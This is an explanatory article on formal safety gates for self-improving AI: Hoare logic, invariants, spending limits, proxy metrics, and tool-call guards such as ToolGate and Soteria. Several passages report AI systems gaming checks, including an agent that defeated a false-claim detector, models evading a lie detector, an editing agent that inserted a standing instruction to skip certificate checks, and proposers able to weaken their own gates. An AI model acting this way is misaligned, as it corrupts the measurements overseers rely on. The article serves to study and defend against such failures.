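# Formal invariants and proof obligations as safety gates for self-improving AI

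## What is a formal gate on a self-improving AI?

A formal gate is a procedure that checks a step proposed by an AI system before the step is executed. The step goes ahead only if certain conditions, written in a logical or programming language, hold, or if someone supplies a proof that they will hold. Otherwise the process halts. Programmers have attached such conditions to ordinary software since the late 1960s. They matter for AI because of recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which each version of an AI system helps produce the next, so a mistake in one version can pass to all later versions.

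The mathematician I. J. Good described machines that could design better machines in 1965. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats his proposal as a feedback process in technological development that can involve AI agents, human researchers, automated evaluators and computers together, so no single program has to rewrite itself. Mint's *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* reports that some companies count any feedback from AI into model improvement, while others count only fully autonomous improvement. The broader definition is more useful for studying gates, because a bad change does the same damage whether a program or a person approved it.

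### The update loop

The running version of the system, called the incumbent, leaves a record of what succeeded and what failed. A proposer, which may be the same model, a second model or a team of people with AI help, studies that record and suggests an update. If the gate accepts the update, the changed version becomes the new incumbent and the cycle repeats. Otherwise a fallback runs, which in the simplest case is the old incumbent. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) divides the same cycle into diagnosing limitations, generating candidate revisions, evaluating them and implementing the accepted ones. The gate belongs to the evaluation stage.

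An update can change the model's weights, the numbers that training sets inside the neural network. It can also change the scaffold around the model, which consists of the code that runs the agent, the prompts that instruct it, the tools it can call and the memory it keeps between tasks. Most work on self-improvement changes one of these at a time, according to *Evolving with Open Worlds* (2026). The difference matters for gates because the methods of program proof apply to scaffold code, while nobody can read off how billions of weights affect behaviour. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) warns that frozen weights are not enough evidence that self-modification will level off, because the scaffold can keep expanding the set of changes the agent can make.

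Pu and colleagues describe an experiment by Roesner and Kohno on Hyperagents, a system in which one agent can edit a second agent and its own editing procedure. The system was given benchmark tasks that used self-signed certificates, which a browser would normally refuse. The editing agent responded by adding a standing instruction to skip certificate checks. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code on harmless tasks, even after further rounds on a clean benchmark. A gate could require, for example, that no generated program turn off certificate checking. This would be easier to enforce on the programs than on the instruction, which is written in plain English.

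*Audit the Scaffold* describes a scaffold in which the verifiers are among the parts that can be changed. If the gate is one of them, the proposer can propose a weaker gate.

### How much of the loop AI runs today

The most detailed outside evidence concerns Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had eleven weeks of access to the company's internal data and staff for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's rate of improvement on well-specified tasks was about twice that of March 2024 to October 2025, with a possible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI. METR considered both numbers highly uncertain. On benchmark scores alone, the rate was 1.9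 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to a passage quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The benchmarks also favour tasks with easily verified answers, which may make the trend look stronger than it is.

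Anthropic claimed in May that Claude had written 80% of its merged code, though Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, doubts what such numbers prove. In September the company reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its model research and development. According to Mint, this means that Claude can complete most of a given task from a high-level prompt, under human supervision. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore et al., 2026), a RAND paper from October, found no disclosed system that sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. A rough calculation in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026), made in September before METR published, suggested that the feedback loops were not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration by themselves, though they appeared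 to be strengthening.

It is much less clear where the process would lead. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) argues that researchers lack even clear frameworks for thinking about the likely outcomes. Conitzer describes a working group asked to list the conditions under which RSI could reasonably go ahead. The group listed many, ranging from fewer cyber vulnerabilities to an assurance that the resulting AI would not take over most of the universe with space probes. He attributes this range to the different futures the members had in mind. Some pictured a stronger version of today's AI that stays mostly in the digital world, while others pictured an AI that runs factories and robots but still reasons in terms people can follow. He adds the possibility of an AI that conceives of the world in ways people cannot grasp, and he is not sure how one would argue that the process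 would stop before reaching it.

A gate can work without a full forecast of the system's behavior. For example, a spending limit constrains a more capable agent as well as a less capable one, as long as all the money passes through the gate. But someone has to write the gate's condition in terms that still refer to the right things after the system has changed, and it is hard to see who could do that in Conitzer's last case.

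The gates that companies adopt are simpler. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a 14-day wait before the company uses a new frontier model to improve future ones, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reported. The rule sets a precise waiting period but places no requirement on what the new model does.

### Preconditions, postconditions and invariants

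The standard notation for conditions on programs comes from the computer scientist Tony Hoare, who in 1969 published a set of rules for proving facts about code. Programmers now call it Hoare logic. Its basic statement is the Hoare triple:

{P} C {Q}

Here C is a piece of program, P is its precondition, which must be true before C may run, and Q is its postcondition, which must be true of the result. The triple means that if P holds beforehand and C finishes, Q holds afterwards. For example, {x = 3} x := x + 1 {x = 4} is correct, while {x > 3} x := x + 1 {x > 5} is wrong, because x could start at 4 and end at 5. A triple of this kind doesn't guarantee that C finishes, which requires a separate proof.

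In the 1980s Bertrand Meyer built the idea into a programming language, Eiffel, and called it design by contract. An operation's precondition P and postcondition Q form its contract. The caller must make sure that P holds, and the code must then make Q true. Eiffel can check contracts while a program runs, whereas Hoare aimed to prove them beforehand, and gates on AI systems can be of either kind.

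A contract covers one operation, while an invariant is a property that must hold in every state the system reaches and after every update. To prove an invariant by induction, it is enough to show that it holds at the start and that every operation preserves it. A proof obligation is a statement that someone must prove before an operation or update may proceed. These obligations follow from the specification, which formally defines what counts as correct or safe.

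### A budget of 100

Suppose an agent can make payments from a budget of 100. A counter called "spent" starts at 0, and the invariant is

spent ≤ 100

The payment operation has the precondition

amount ≥ 0 and spent + amount ≤ 100

and the postcondition

new spent = old spent + amount

When a payment meets the precondition, the postcondition says that the counter's new value is old spent + amount. The second half of the precondition ensures that this sum is at most 100, so the invariant still holds after the payment. The invariant also holds at the start, since 0 ≤ 100. If only the payment operation can change the counter, the invariant therefore holds after any number of payments in any order.

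If the agent has already spent 80 and asks to pay 30, the total would be 110, so the precondition is false and the gate blocks the call before any money moves. The counter stays at 80. A request for 20 would pass and bring the counter to exactly 100. Even a good reason for spending the 30 would not change the result.

The condition amount ≥ 0 is necessary, even though the proof never used it. Without it, an agent that had paid out 80 could record a payment of −50 that returned no money, lowering the counter to 30, and then pay out 70. The counter would be at 100 and the invariant would hold, but 150 would have left the account.

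The agent then proposes an update: new payment code, which it claims is faster. Inspecting one request is no longer enough, because the new code will handle requests that nobody has seen yet. Write pay′ for the new code and s for the value of the counter before a payment. The gate must have a proof, for all values of s and amount, that

{spent = s and amount ≥ 0 and s + amount ≤ 100} pay′ {spent = s + amount}

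Besides this triple, the proof must show that the sum leaving the account equals the amount pay′ records, that no other part of the new version moves money or writes to the counter, and that every payment still passes through the gate. It must also cover the hand-over, because if the incumbent has spent 80 and its successor starts counting from 0, each later payment can satisfy its contract while the total reaches 180.

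An invariant that fixes too much leaves little room for improvement. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Recursion, Magic* considers an optimising compiler, a program that makes other programs faster without changing what they compute. When it runs on its own source code, it must keep its own input-output behaviour, which is a very strong invariant. In his example the compiler becomes 20% faster, and because a faster compiler has time to search for more speed-ups, the next rounds reach 24% and 24.8%, with a ceiling at 25%. A gate that froze all of an agent's behaviour would be safe, but it would limit improvement in the same way. The budget invariant fixes only one quantity and leaves nearly everything else open to change.

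### Tool calls, reasoning steps and updates

A gate can sit at the tool call, the moment when the agent acts on the outside world by sending a payment, deleting a file or running a command. The values are known by then, so the gate puts 80 and 30 into the formula and computes true or false. Nobody has to prove anything while the agent is running.

A gate can also check the agent's reasoning before it acts. The agent might write, "80 of 100 is spent, so 30 remains, so the payment fits." The gate then checks whether the conclusion follows from the premises, and here it doesn't, because 20 remains, not 30. This catches the mistake earlier, but only if someone can translate the sentence into a formal statement that a checker can handle.

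Updates are the hardest changes to gate, because the gate must cover every state that the new version could reach. Errors in updates also last longest. Approving a bad payment causes one error, but faulty payment code keeps causing errors until someone removes it, and it may help write its own replacement.

Human approval is the obvious alternative to a formal gate. Conitzer fears that people will lose track of what is going on and let the process continue because the AI argues that it is safe. A formal proof leaves less room for persuasion. It may take great ingenuity to find, but a small program can check it line by line, and the check works even if the proposer is untrustworthy.

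### Proofs, tests and proxies

Suppose the new payment code fails to update the counter when the amount is exactly 37. A test suite that tries only 10, 20 and 50 will pass. A proof of the triple must cover every input within the model, including 37. The proof attempt fails because the counter keeps its old value at 37, which makes the postcondition false.

A proof guarantees a property only within a model. Suppose a proof treats numbers as integers of any size, but the code runs on a machine whose 32-bit integers wrap around when they grow too large. At spent = 80, a request for 2,147,483,647 produces a sum that wraps to a large negative number. That number is below the limit of 100, so the payment passes. The proof's reasoning is valid, but its assumption about arithmetic is false for this machine. The trusted base is everything that must be correct for a proof's guarantee to hold in practice: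 the checker, the compiler, the hardware, the specification and the assumptions about the world.

A gate is sound if it never accepts something that violates the property it checks, and complete if it never rejects something that has the property. The payment gate is both, under its assumptions, because it only has to compare two numbers. A gate that refused all payments would be sound but useless. A gate that requires a proof for each update can be sound without being complete, because it rejects correct code whenever the proposer fails to find a proof.

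Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design, would rewrite itself only after proving that the rewrite was beneficial. Working systems tend instead to accept updates based on a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people want, such as a benchmark score, a classifier's output or a reward model's prediction of human ratings. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that edits its own code, judges its variants by their scores on programming benchmarks. Such a gate can strictly enforce a score requirement and still admit a harmful change, because the score does not measure safety.

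It also matters who sets the proxy. In Harvard Gazette's *Who knew self-improvement could be so terrifying?* (2026), the law and computer science professor Jonathan Zittrain asks how anyone knows what counts as a "better" AI, and suggests that people might have each new version refine the definition. If they do, by the tenth update the gate could be checking a condition that no person wrote.

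## Why do errors grow when each update builds on the last?

Suppose an AI system gets 1% of its steps wrong, and an error at one step doesn't change the chance of an error at the next. The chance that 100 steps are all correct is 0.99^100, or 36.6%, so 63.4% of 100-step runs contain at least one error. A step can be a tool call, a line of reasoning or an update, and errors in updates last longest.

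### What halting buys and what it costs

Now suppose a check follows every step, catches 90% of errors and halts the run whenever it catches one. The check cannot correct errors, so 36.6% of runs still finish without any. In 57.1% of runs, the check catches the first error and halts the run. In the remaining 6.3%, it misses the first error and the run continues. Roughly two in five of these runs halt later, when the check catches another error. The rest, 3.9% of all runs, finish with undetected errors.

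The check raises the share of finished runs that are clean from 36.6% to 90.4%, but about 60% of runs produce no result. If the check also gives false alarms, halting on 1% of correct steps, the share of all runs that finish clean falls from 36.6% to 13.4%.

Instead of halting when a check fails, the system could redo the step until the check passes. Every run then finishes and 90.4% are clean, but the other 9.6% contain a hidden error, compared with 3.9% under the halting policy.

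A sound gate never accepts an update that breaks the property it checks, so if the first version has that property, the hundredth does too. But working systems mostly rely on tests and scores, which miss some errors, and the chance that at least one error has got through grows with each update.

### When errors are not independent

Real errors are rarely independent, and the effect depends on what they are correlated with. Suppose 1% of runs get every step wrong and 99% get every step right. The average error rate is still 1% per step, but 99% of runs finish without an error. Errors that cluster in a few runs therefore affect fewer runs than independent errors would at the same average rate.

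Error growth is much worse if the check tends to miss the same errors that the system tends to make. Two independent checks that each catch 90% of errors will together miss 1%, while two copies of one check will miss 10%. A model that reviews its own updates is closer to the second case, because the misconception behind a bad update can also lead the model to approve it. Pu and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Chen and others that coupled a model that generates tasks with one that solves them, and the two increasingly agreed on wrong answers. Retrying doesn't help much either, because the new attempt may contain the same error and the check may miss it again.

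### Errors in the record

An error can also make later errors more likely. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, began with the case where it doesn't. If each step is correct with probability p, a run of

ln 0.5 / ln p

steps has a 50% chance of being entirely correct. That gives 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%, so small gains in reliability compound as well.

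They then measured whether accuracy stays constant. The models received a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. Each turn named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first step, but within 15 turns even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of having made no mistakes.

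To find out why errors grow, Sinha and colleagues rewrote models' conversation histories to contain a chosen share of wrong answers. With a fully correct history, accuracy at turn 100 was still below its starting level, so length alone did some harm. Adding wrong answers lowered it further. Length did little harm to models with more than 200 billion parameters, but their accuracy still fell as the share of wrong answers rose. The researchers call this effect of earlier errors self-conditioning. Their explanation is that models are trained to continue a text in the most likely way, and after many wrong sums, another wrong sum is likely.

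Self-conditioning would leave the share of clean runs at 36.6%, because those runs contain no earlier errors to condition on. In the 6.3% of runs that continue past a missed error, it would raise the rate of further errors above 1% per step.

The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering, even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because their reasoning did not refer back to those answers. Removing the history also helped models that did not reason first, but asking them to check their own answers did not fully solve the problem. These remedies may be harder to use in self-improvement, because a proposer has to study the record of earlier versions to decide what to change. The experiment also tested 2025 models within single conversations, so it is only indirect evidence about errors across updates.

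Pu and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Zhao and others in which storing records of harmless tasks made agents more likely to act unsafely. Storing refusals made them less likely to do so, but also made them refuse too often. In another experiment that Pu and colleagues cite, edits to shared prompts or workspaces interfered with tasks the agent had handled earlier. An update can therefore pass its own test and still damage something an older update had fixed.

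### Why optimisation separates a proxy from the goal

The errors discussed so far are ones a check could recognise. Often nobody can write down the goal precisely enough to check it, so developers use a proxy. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which they would prefer, and training pushes the AI model towards answers the reward model rates highly. AI feedback replaces many of the human comparisons with a model's judgments. Benchmark selection is a simpler method, in which developers run each candidate on a fixed set of tasks and favour those with the highest scores.

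Suppose the measured score equals true quality plus an independent error, and both follow bell curves of the same width. A candidate that scores 10 points above average is then, on average, only 5 points better, and the other 5 points are error. In this example, picking the top scorer from a larger pool raises both the true quality and the error of the winner, on average. If the errors can be much larger than the differences in quality, however, the winner may be the candidate with the largest error. A proposer that learns from past scores can produce such errors systematically. This is Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

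Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that a gap between proxy and goal is unavoidable. The available model may be unable to represent the ideal behaviour, the training data is finite, training stops before finding the best solution, and the objective only approximates what the developers want. They cite recent mathematical results showing that strong optimisation of the proxy eventually lowers the true value, and argue that nobody can locate the point where this happens in advance without a mathematical description of the gap. They conclude that developers of general-purpose AI need a limit on how far they optimise. They judge the harmful case to be the likely default because it seems plausible, and nobody has measured it for today's systems, but the difficulty of locating that point is a problem even without such a measurement.

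Recursion makes it harder to know how much optimisation has occurred. Each round starts from a version that earlier rounds selected for a high score, so many rounds of mild selection can add up to strong selection.

The proxies also become outdated. A reward model trained on one version's answers may have to judge a successor whose answers look quite different. People can collect new comparisons, but this is slow, and they may struggle to judge the answers as the work gets harder. With AI feedback, the judge may miss the same errors as the successor. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) warns that an agent can over-optimise to a judge's hidden biases. Reusing a benchmark also makes it less reliable, since every round of acceptances and rejections reveals something about the test.

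An accurate test can also mislead if replacing the current system changes the test conditions. For example, other drivers react to a new self-driving policy, so a policy that looked better against their old behaviour may do worse on the road. *When Better Gets Worse* (2026) examined this problem in controlled, multi-agent and driving simulations. A small evaluation error can reverse the choice between the candidate and the current system when they perform about equally, but not when one is clearly better. The paper therefore recommends reserving scarce deployment tests for decisions they could change.

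### Reward hacking since 2022

In 2022, Leo Gao and colleagues used a large reward model in place of human judgment, trained smaller reward models as proxies for it, and optimised against the proxies. As *Qualixar OS* (2026) summarises the result, continued training eventually reduced true performance while the proxy score kept rising.

The same pattern can occur without training, when a system generates several answers and returns the one its reward model rates highest. In a 2025 study by Khalaf and others, which Pu and colleagues summarise, stronger selection could keep raising the reward model's score after the true reward had begun to fall. In the same year, Cundy and Gleave trained models against a lie detector meant to discourage lying, and in some settings the models learned to evade it. Training against the detector could also reward lies that it missed.

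Studies from 2026 examine systems that generate more of their own feedback. Pu and colleagues report that model-written reviews became more favourable while the code got worse, and that tests the agents wrote themselves rewarded behaviour that failed in deployment. In automated research, simpler ideas raised the average reward without improving the best result. These experiments used different systems and measures, so they don't establish a common failure rate for proxies. They do show that a rising score is weak evidence of improvement when the same loop produces both the work and the assessment.

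A common precaution is to keep some tasks out of the loop. *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) treats the score that drives evolution as a proxy that evolution may exploit, and reports results on held-out tasks. It also checks for agents that merely agree with each other and for teams whose members become too alike, because the score could rise in either case.

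### Five accepted updates that halve the true score

Even a perfectly reliable test can accept updates that make a program worse. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove this in *The Self-Improvement Problem* with a chain of programs. The proof uses 10 tasks and a time limit of T steps per task. A program's true score is the number of tasks it eventually solves, and its measured score is the number it solves within the limit. The gate accepts an update exactly when the measured score rises.

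Number the tasks from 0 to 9 and the programs from 0 to 5. Program i, written pᵢ, behaves as follows:

- On tasks numbered below i, it gives the correct answer immediately.
- On tasks numbered from i up to 9 − i, it waits for T + 1 steps and then gives the correct answer.
- On the remaining tasks, those numbered 10 − i or higher, it gives a wrong answer.

Program pᵢ solves i tasks quickly and 10 − 2i slowly (none for p₅), so its measured score is i and its true score is i + (10 − 2i) = 10 − i.

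| Program | Solved in time | Solved too late | Failed | Measured score | True score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| p₀ | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| p₁ | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| p₂ | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| p₃ | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| p₄ | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| p₅ | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Each update makes one slow solution fast and loses another slow one. The gate counts the gain but not the loss, because the lost solution always took longer than the gate's time limit and so was never counted as solved. Over five accepted updates, the measured score rises from 0 to 5 while the true score falls from 10 to 5.

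None of the programs inspects the gate or tries to deceive it, and the gate measures the score correctly. A stricter gate that also required every task passed so far to stay passed would accept the same five updates, since each update still solves those tasks within the limit. The problem differs from the limits that Moser and colleagues prove for automatic gates in general, which depend on programs that can refer to the gate's own decision.

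Their remedy is to keep the short limit for routine rounds and occasionally re-evaluate with a longer one. With enough time for the slow answers, p₀ scores 10 and p₁ scores 9, so the loss from the first update becomes visible. Deciding how often to do this is harder, because nobody yet knows how fast the true score could fall between the longer evaluations if the proposer adapts to the schedule.

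The programs are artificial, and the proof does not show how often real updates form such a chain. But a real system could plausibly make the same trade. For example, a coding agent that gives up early on hard problems may finish more easy ones before a timeout, which would raise its benchmark score.

### Benchmark selection in the Darwin Gödel Machine

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested selection by benchmark performance on agents that edit their own code. They began with one simple coding agent built around a model with frozen weights. In each iteration, the system chose a parent from an archive of agents. The parent analyzed its benchmark logs, proposed a feature and added it to its own codebase. The resulting agent then attempted benchmark tasks.

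An agent entered the archive if it compiled and could still edit a codebase, even if it did not outscore its parent. When choosing parents, the system favored agents with higher scores and agents with fewer working offspring. To save money, it tested new agents on 10 tasks first, then on 50 more if they passed the basic test. On SWE-bench, a set of real programming problems, only the strongest went on to 200.

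After 80 iterations, the best agent solved 50.0% of SWE-bench tasks, up from 20.0%. On Polyglot, a benchmark with several programming languages, the share of tasks solved rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The changes included more precise editing tools and a workflow that made several attempts and picked the best.

The gains extended beyond the test on which the agent evolved. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the starting agent's 14.2%. Evolving on Polyglot raised the SWE-bench score less, from 20.0% to 24.5%. The evolved design also helped a different model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which solved 19.0% of SWE-bench tasks with the starting design and 59.5% with the evolved one. The benchmark remained a fairly good proxy for coding ability over these 80 iterations.

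A bad update can also hold back later ones. In the same experiment, Zhang and colleagues ran a version without the archive, in which each new agent had to build on the latest working one. A poor modification made later improvements harder, and this version did worse on both benchmarks. With the archive, the system could return to an older agent or keep a weak one whose descendants might do better. At iterations 4 and 56 of the SWE-bench run, agents scored below their parents, but the same line later produced an agent that scored higher than all its predecessors. The archive helps with search, but it doesn't help detect errors that the benchmark doesn't measure.

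Zhang and colleagues warn that if benchmarks omit safety, the self-improvement loop could amplify misalignment from one generation to the next. They ran the agents in isolated environments and found no evidence of malicious behaviour. In a separate experiment on reducing false claims, however, the project's researchers reported that an agent improved its score by defeating the check for such claims, while the underlying problem remained. Agents could not edit the archive or the rule for choosing parents, and this result suggests that they should not be able to edit the means of measurement either.

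### Measuring drift

A system can also monitor how far it has moved from where it started. *SAHOO* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) combined changes in the meaning, statistical distribution, structure and vocabulary of outputs into a Goal Drift Index. Meaning had the largest weight, 0.38, and vocabulary the smallest, 0.12. The researchers learned the weights from human-assigned drift labels and set the warning threshold at 0.44.

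The experiment ran Qwen3-8B on 189 tasks, with up to 20 improvement cycles per task. The tasks came in equal parts from HumanEval (code), GSM8K (mathematics) and TruthfulQA (resistance to common misconceptions).

| Domain | Quality before | Quality after | Relative gain | Mean drift index | Constraint violations |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Code | 0.672 | 0.795 | 18.3% | 0.320 | 0 |
| Mathematics | 0.689 | 0.805 | 16.8% | 0.330 | 0 |
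| Truthfulness | 0.678 | 0.704 | 3.8% | 0.354 | 170 |

Average drift stayed below the threshold in all three domains, but there were 170 truthfulness violations, including 91 for fabrication and 48 for overconfidence. The constraints that were never violated, such as valid code syntax, were easier to verify. Early cycles brought improvement with little drift, while later gains came with more drift, and Sahoo and colleagues suggest stopping after about five to seven cycles.

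The index is a proxy. A model also changes the meaning of its output when it corrects wrong answers, and it can fabricate a fact without changing its style much. The calibration used only 18 tasks with three cycles each. The paper also reports the convergence rate as both 27.5% and 91.5%, each time with the same count, 173 of 189, which matches the higher rate. Because the cycles ran within individual tasks, the results provide little evidence about agents that carry changes from one task to the next over many generations.

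SAHOO also uses what its developers call a constraint-preserving loss. A loss is the number that training tries to reduce, and the usual way to include a constraint is to add a penalty:

total loss = task loss + λ × violations

Here λ is the penalty for each violation. Suppose λ is 2, and one fabricated answer reduces the task loss by 3. The total loss falls by 1, so training favours the fabrication. Raising λ above 3 would change this result, but a larger reduction in task loss could reverse it again. A gate would reject the update regardless of the gain, as long as its rule forbids fabrication and it detects the fabricated answer.

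SAHOO's stopping rules are closer to a gate. A run halts if the drift index crosses its threshold, if the estimated risk of losing earlier gains becomes too high, or if constraint preservation falls to zero in any cycle. Constraint preservation is the fraction of constraints satisfied, so the last rule, read literally, lets a run continue after breaking some of them.

### When the metric changes with the agent

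One response to a metric that is no longer useful is to improve it as the agent improves. According to *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), self-improving agents have usually relied on a fixed benchmark or verifier staying valid throughout. If evaluators can evolve too, the test can become harder and cover new kinds of work, but it can also become easier, and the scores alone will not show which has happened.

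Pu and colleagues describe such a failure in *Who Grades the Grader?*, a July 2026 paper on evaluation metrics that evolve together with agents' skills. When the researchers removed the evaluation's fixed reference points, a metric for generated reports eventually passed almost all of them, while a separate skill score improved. The pass rate and the skill score both suggested success, but the metric could now hardly tell good reports from bad ones. If a system uses such a metric to choose which updates to keep, the failure can carry over into later rounds.

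In *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026), reviewers and graders evolve alongside the agents that write papers, prove theorems and produce code, but they remain anchored to outside evidence, namely existing decisions, grades and accept-or-reject labels. The criterion changes only at set boundaries between periods, and each version is valid only within its own period. An agent that scores 85 after a boundary is therefore not necessarily better than one that scored 80 before it. To compare them, someone has to score both under the same criterion.

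Anchors make it harder for an evaluator to drift towards approving everything, but they consist of judgments about past work. When agents produce work unlike the labelled examples, an evaluator can match every label and still misjudge the new work.

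## How do conditions on tool calls stop an agent?

The payment gate used one counter to guard one tool. The same kind of gate can guard every tool an agent uses, but it protects only what the contracts cover.

### One call through ToolGate

In *ToolGate*, Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026) built such a gate for language-model agents that choose among thousands of tools. It keeps a record of trusted facts outside the model's conversation, each with a name, a value and a type. Every tool has a contract with a precondition, which tests the record, and a postcondition, which tests the record and the tool's result together. The model can read a summary of the record, but after the initial setup only an accepted result can change the record.

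In one of their examples, a user asks about today's weather in New York. The program enters the location and date in the record, and the model outputs a plain-language request for a weather tool. A search program finds up to ten tools with suitable descriptions and ranks them. The top candidate's precondition requires the record to contain a location. The gate confirms that it does, so the tool runs and returns 72 degrees and sunny. The postcondition also requires a humidity reading, which is missing, so the gate discards the result, leaves the record unchanged and marks the tool as failed. The second candidate returns the same weather with a humidity of 65. The gate accepts this result, and the weather enters the record, where the model can use it to answer. If every candidate had failed, the run would have ended without an answer.

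The user never asked about humidity, so the first result would have been good enough. But a wrong temperature would have passed, because the postcondition only checks that it is a number. Tests like this catch malformed results much more easily than false ones.

Liu and colleagues sketch a proof that the record stays consistent after any number of calls, provided that it starts out consistent and every result the contracts accept keeps it consistent. The proof uses the same induction as the one for the payment budget. But it covers only the record, and a tool may already have changed the world outside it by the time the gate rejects the tool's result.

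Suppose an agent has spent 80 of its spending limit of 100 and pays 15. The bank moves the money, but its reply lacks a confirmation number. Under ToolGate's procedure, the gate discards the reply, the record still shows 80, and the program tries the next payment tool. The new request passes, since 80 + 15 = 95, and the agent pays another 15. The record now shows 95, but 110 has left the account. Trying another tool is sensible when the first one only looks things up, but after a payment the program should first check whether the money has moved.

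### What ToolGate's checks achieved

Liu and colleagues tested ToolGate on ToolBench, a collection of more than 16,000 web services, and on MCP-Universe, where agents work with live servers. Using GPT-5.2, ToolGate completed an average of 57.0% of tasks across three areas of MCP-Universe. The best competing method, ToolChain*, which plans sequences of calls without contracts, completed 51.5%. On ToolBench the lead was about three points. These leads are small. In two of the three MCP-Universe areas, the lead was two tasks, out of 33 and 40.

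Removing the checks made a larger difference. With both removed, the MCP-Universe average fell from 57.0% to 37.6%. It fell to 52.5% without preconditions alone and to 46.2% without postconditions alone. The results ranked in the same order with a second model, DeepSeek V3.2. The checks also reduced the average number of calls per ToolBench task from 6.78 to 4.21 with GPT-5.2.

The gate rejected 29.4% of tool requests on MCP-Universe. Preconditions accounted for 17.6 percentage points, most often because the model had invented a value such as a file identifier. Postconditions accounted for the other 11.8 points, more than half of them because a tool reported success but returned nothing. Liu and colleagues do not report how many rejected calls would have been harmless, or how many bad calls passed. Their results therefore show that contracts help agents finish tasks, but not that contracts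 prevent harm.

The published algorithm tests the precondition before it generates the tool's arguments, so a condition such as spent + amount ≤ 100 would have no amount to test. The actual software presumably checks arguments at some point, since the reported rejections include invented ones, but a payment gate would need to check them explicitly.

### Rules over a sequence of calls

An agent that opens a customer's account and then authenticates the customer has made two ordinary calls in the wrong order. In *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026) constructed four violations of this type, and a guard that looked at each call in isolation missed all of them: a refund before the required policy check, a change to a file after a money-laundering check had frozen it, a third transfer where the limit was two, and a message sent without fresh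 confirmation after the agent had read untrusted text.

Their system, ContrAgent, writes such rules in temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. "Authenticate before access" becomes

(¬access U authenticate) ∨ G ¬access

Here ¬ means "not", U means "until", ∨ means "or" and G means "always". The rule is that the agent either doesn't access the account until authentication happens, or never accesses it. The second half is necessary because an agent that never accesses the account hasn't broken any rule.

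A program can turn this formula into a state machine with three states: waiting, authenticated and violated. The machine starts in waiting. Authentication moves it to authenticated, where it stays. An access attempt during waiting would move it to violated. Before each call, the gate computes which state the call would lead to and blocks the call if that state is violated. The gate doesn't need to reread the history, so the time per check doesn't grow with the number of past calls.

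As written, the rule lets one authentication give access to every account for the rest of the session. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai et al., 2026) uses rules that also compare the details of different calls. For example, an airline agent may cancel a reservation only if an earlier call confirmed that the customer had not yet flown any part of that same reservation. Another rule requires a refund amount to come from a reservation lookup, so the model cannot make up a number.

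A ToolGate-style precondition could enforce many rules about the past if the record stored the right flags and counters. Rules about the future are harder to enforce. If an agent must read back every file it writes, no single call breaks the rule, and the omission becomes certain only when the session ends. ContrAgent reminds the agent of such unfinished duties at the end and records a failure if it still doesn't act. A stricter rule can require the read to be the next action, so the gate can refuse any other.

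Agent-C (Kamath et al., 2025) applies rules about order while the model is still generating a call. According to Xiao and colleagues, it solves a logic problem over the history at each call and needs control over the model's individual tokens, the word fragments that make up its text. A company that rents a model from another firm may not have that control.

### Checking a plan before the first call

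A gate that blocks a bad call can still leave the agent stuck halfway through a task. For instance, the agent may cancel a customer's old booking and then find that the rules forbid the new one. Soteria, a system by He and colleagues, reduces this risk by making the agent write a plan and checking it before any tool runs.

The plan is a kind of flowchart in which each step makes at most one tool call, and conditions on the results determine which step comes next. Soteria translates the plan for Dafny, a program that proves facts about code automatically. Dafny then tries to prove that every call will meet its precondition, that the plan cannot get stuck, and that every path through it obeys every policy rule.

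In one example, the plan looks up a reservation and cancels it if the customer booked it at most 24 hours ago. To check the policy, Soteria keeps an imaginary log of the calls along each path. On the path that cancels, the log contains no check for flights already flown, so Dafny cannot prove that the plan follows the rule about them. Soteria rejects the plan and returns the failed rule to the model, which can retry up to eight times. If no plan passes, Soteria uses the best partly verified one.

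The model carrying out the plan can still depart from it. A monitor therefore checks each proposed call, together with the history of actual calls, against the rules and blocks the call if it would break one. The model can then use the plan to see what it can do instead. If a tool's result fails its postcondition, Soteria aborts the whole run, because the proofs about the plan assumed that the postcondition would hold. Aborting the run would have prevented the second payment in the example of the missing confirmation number.

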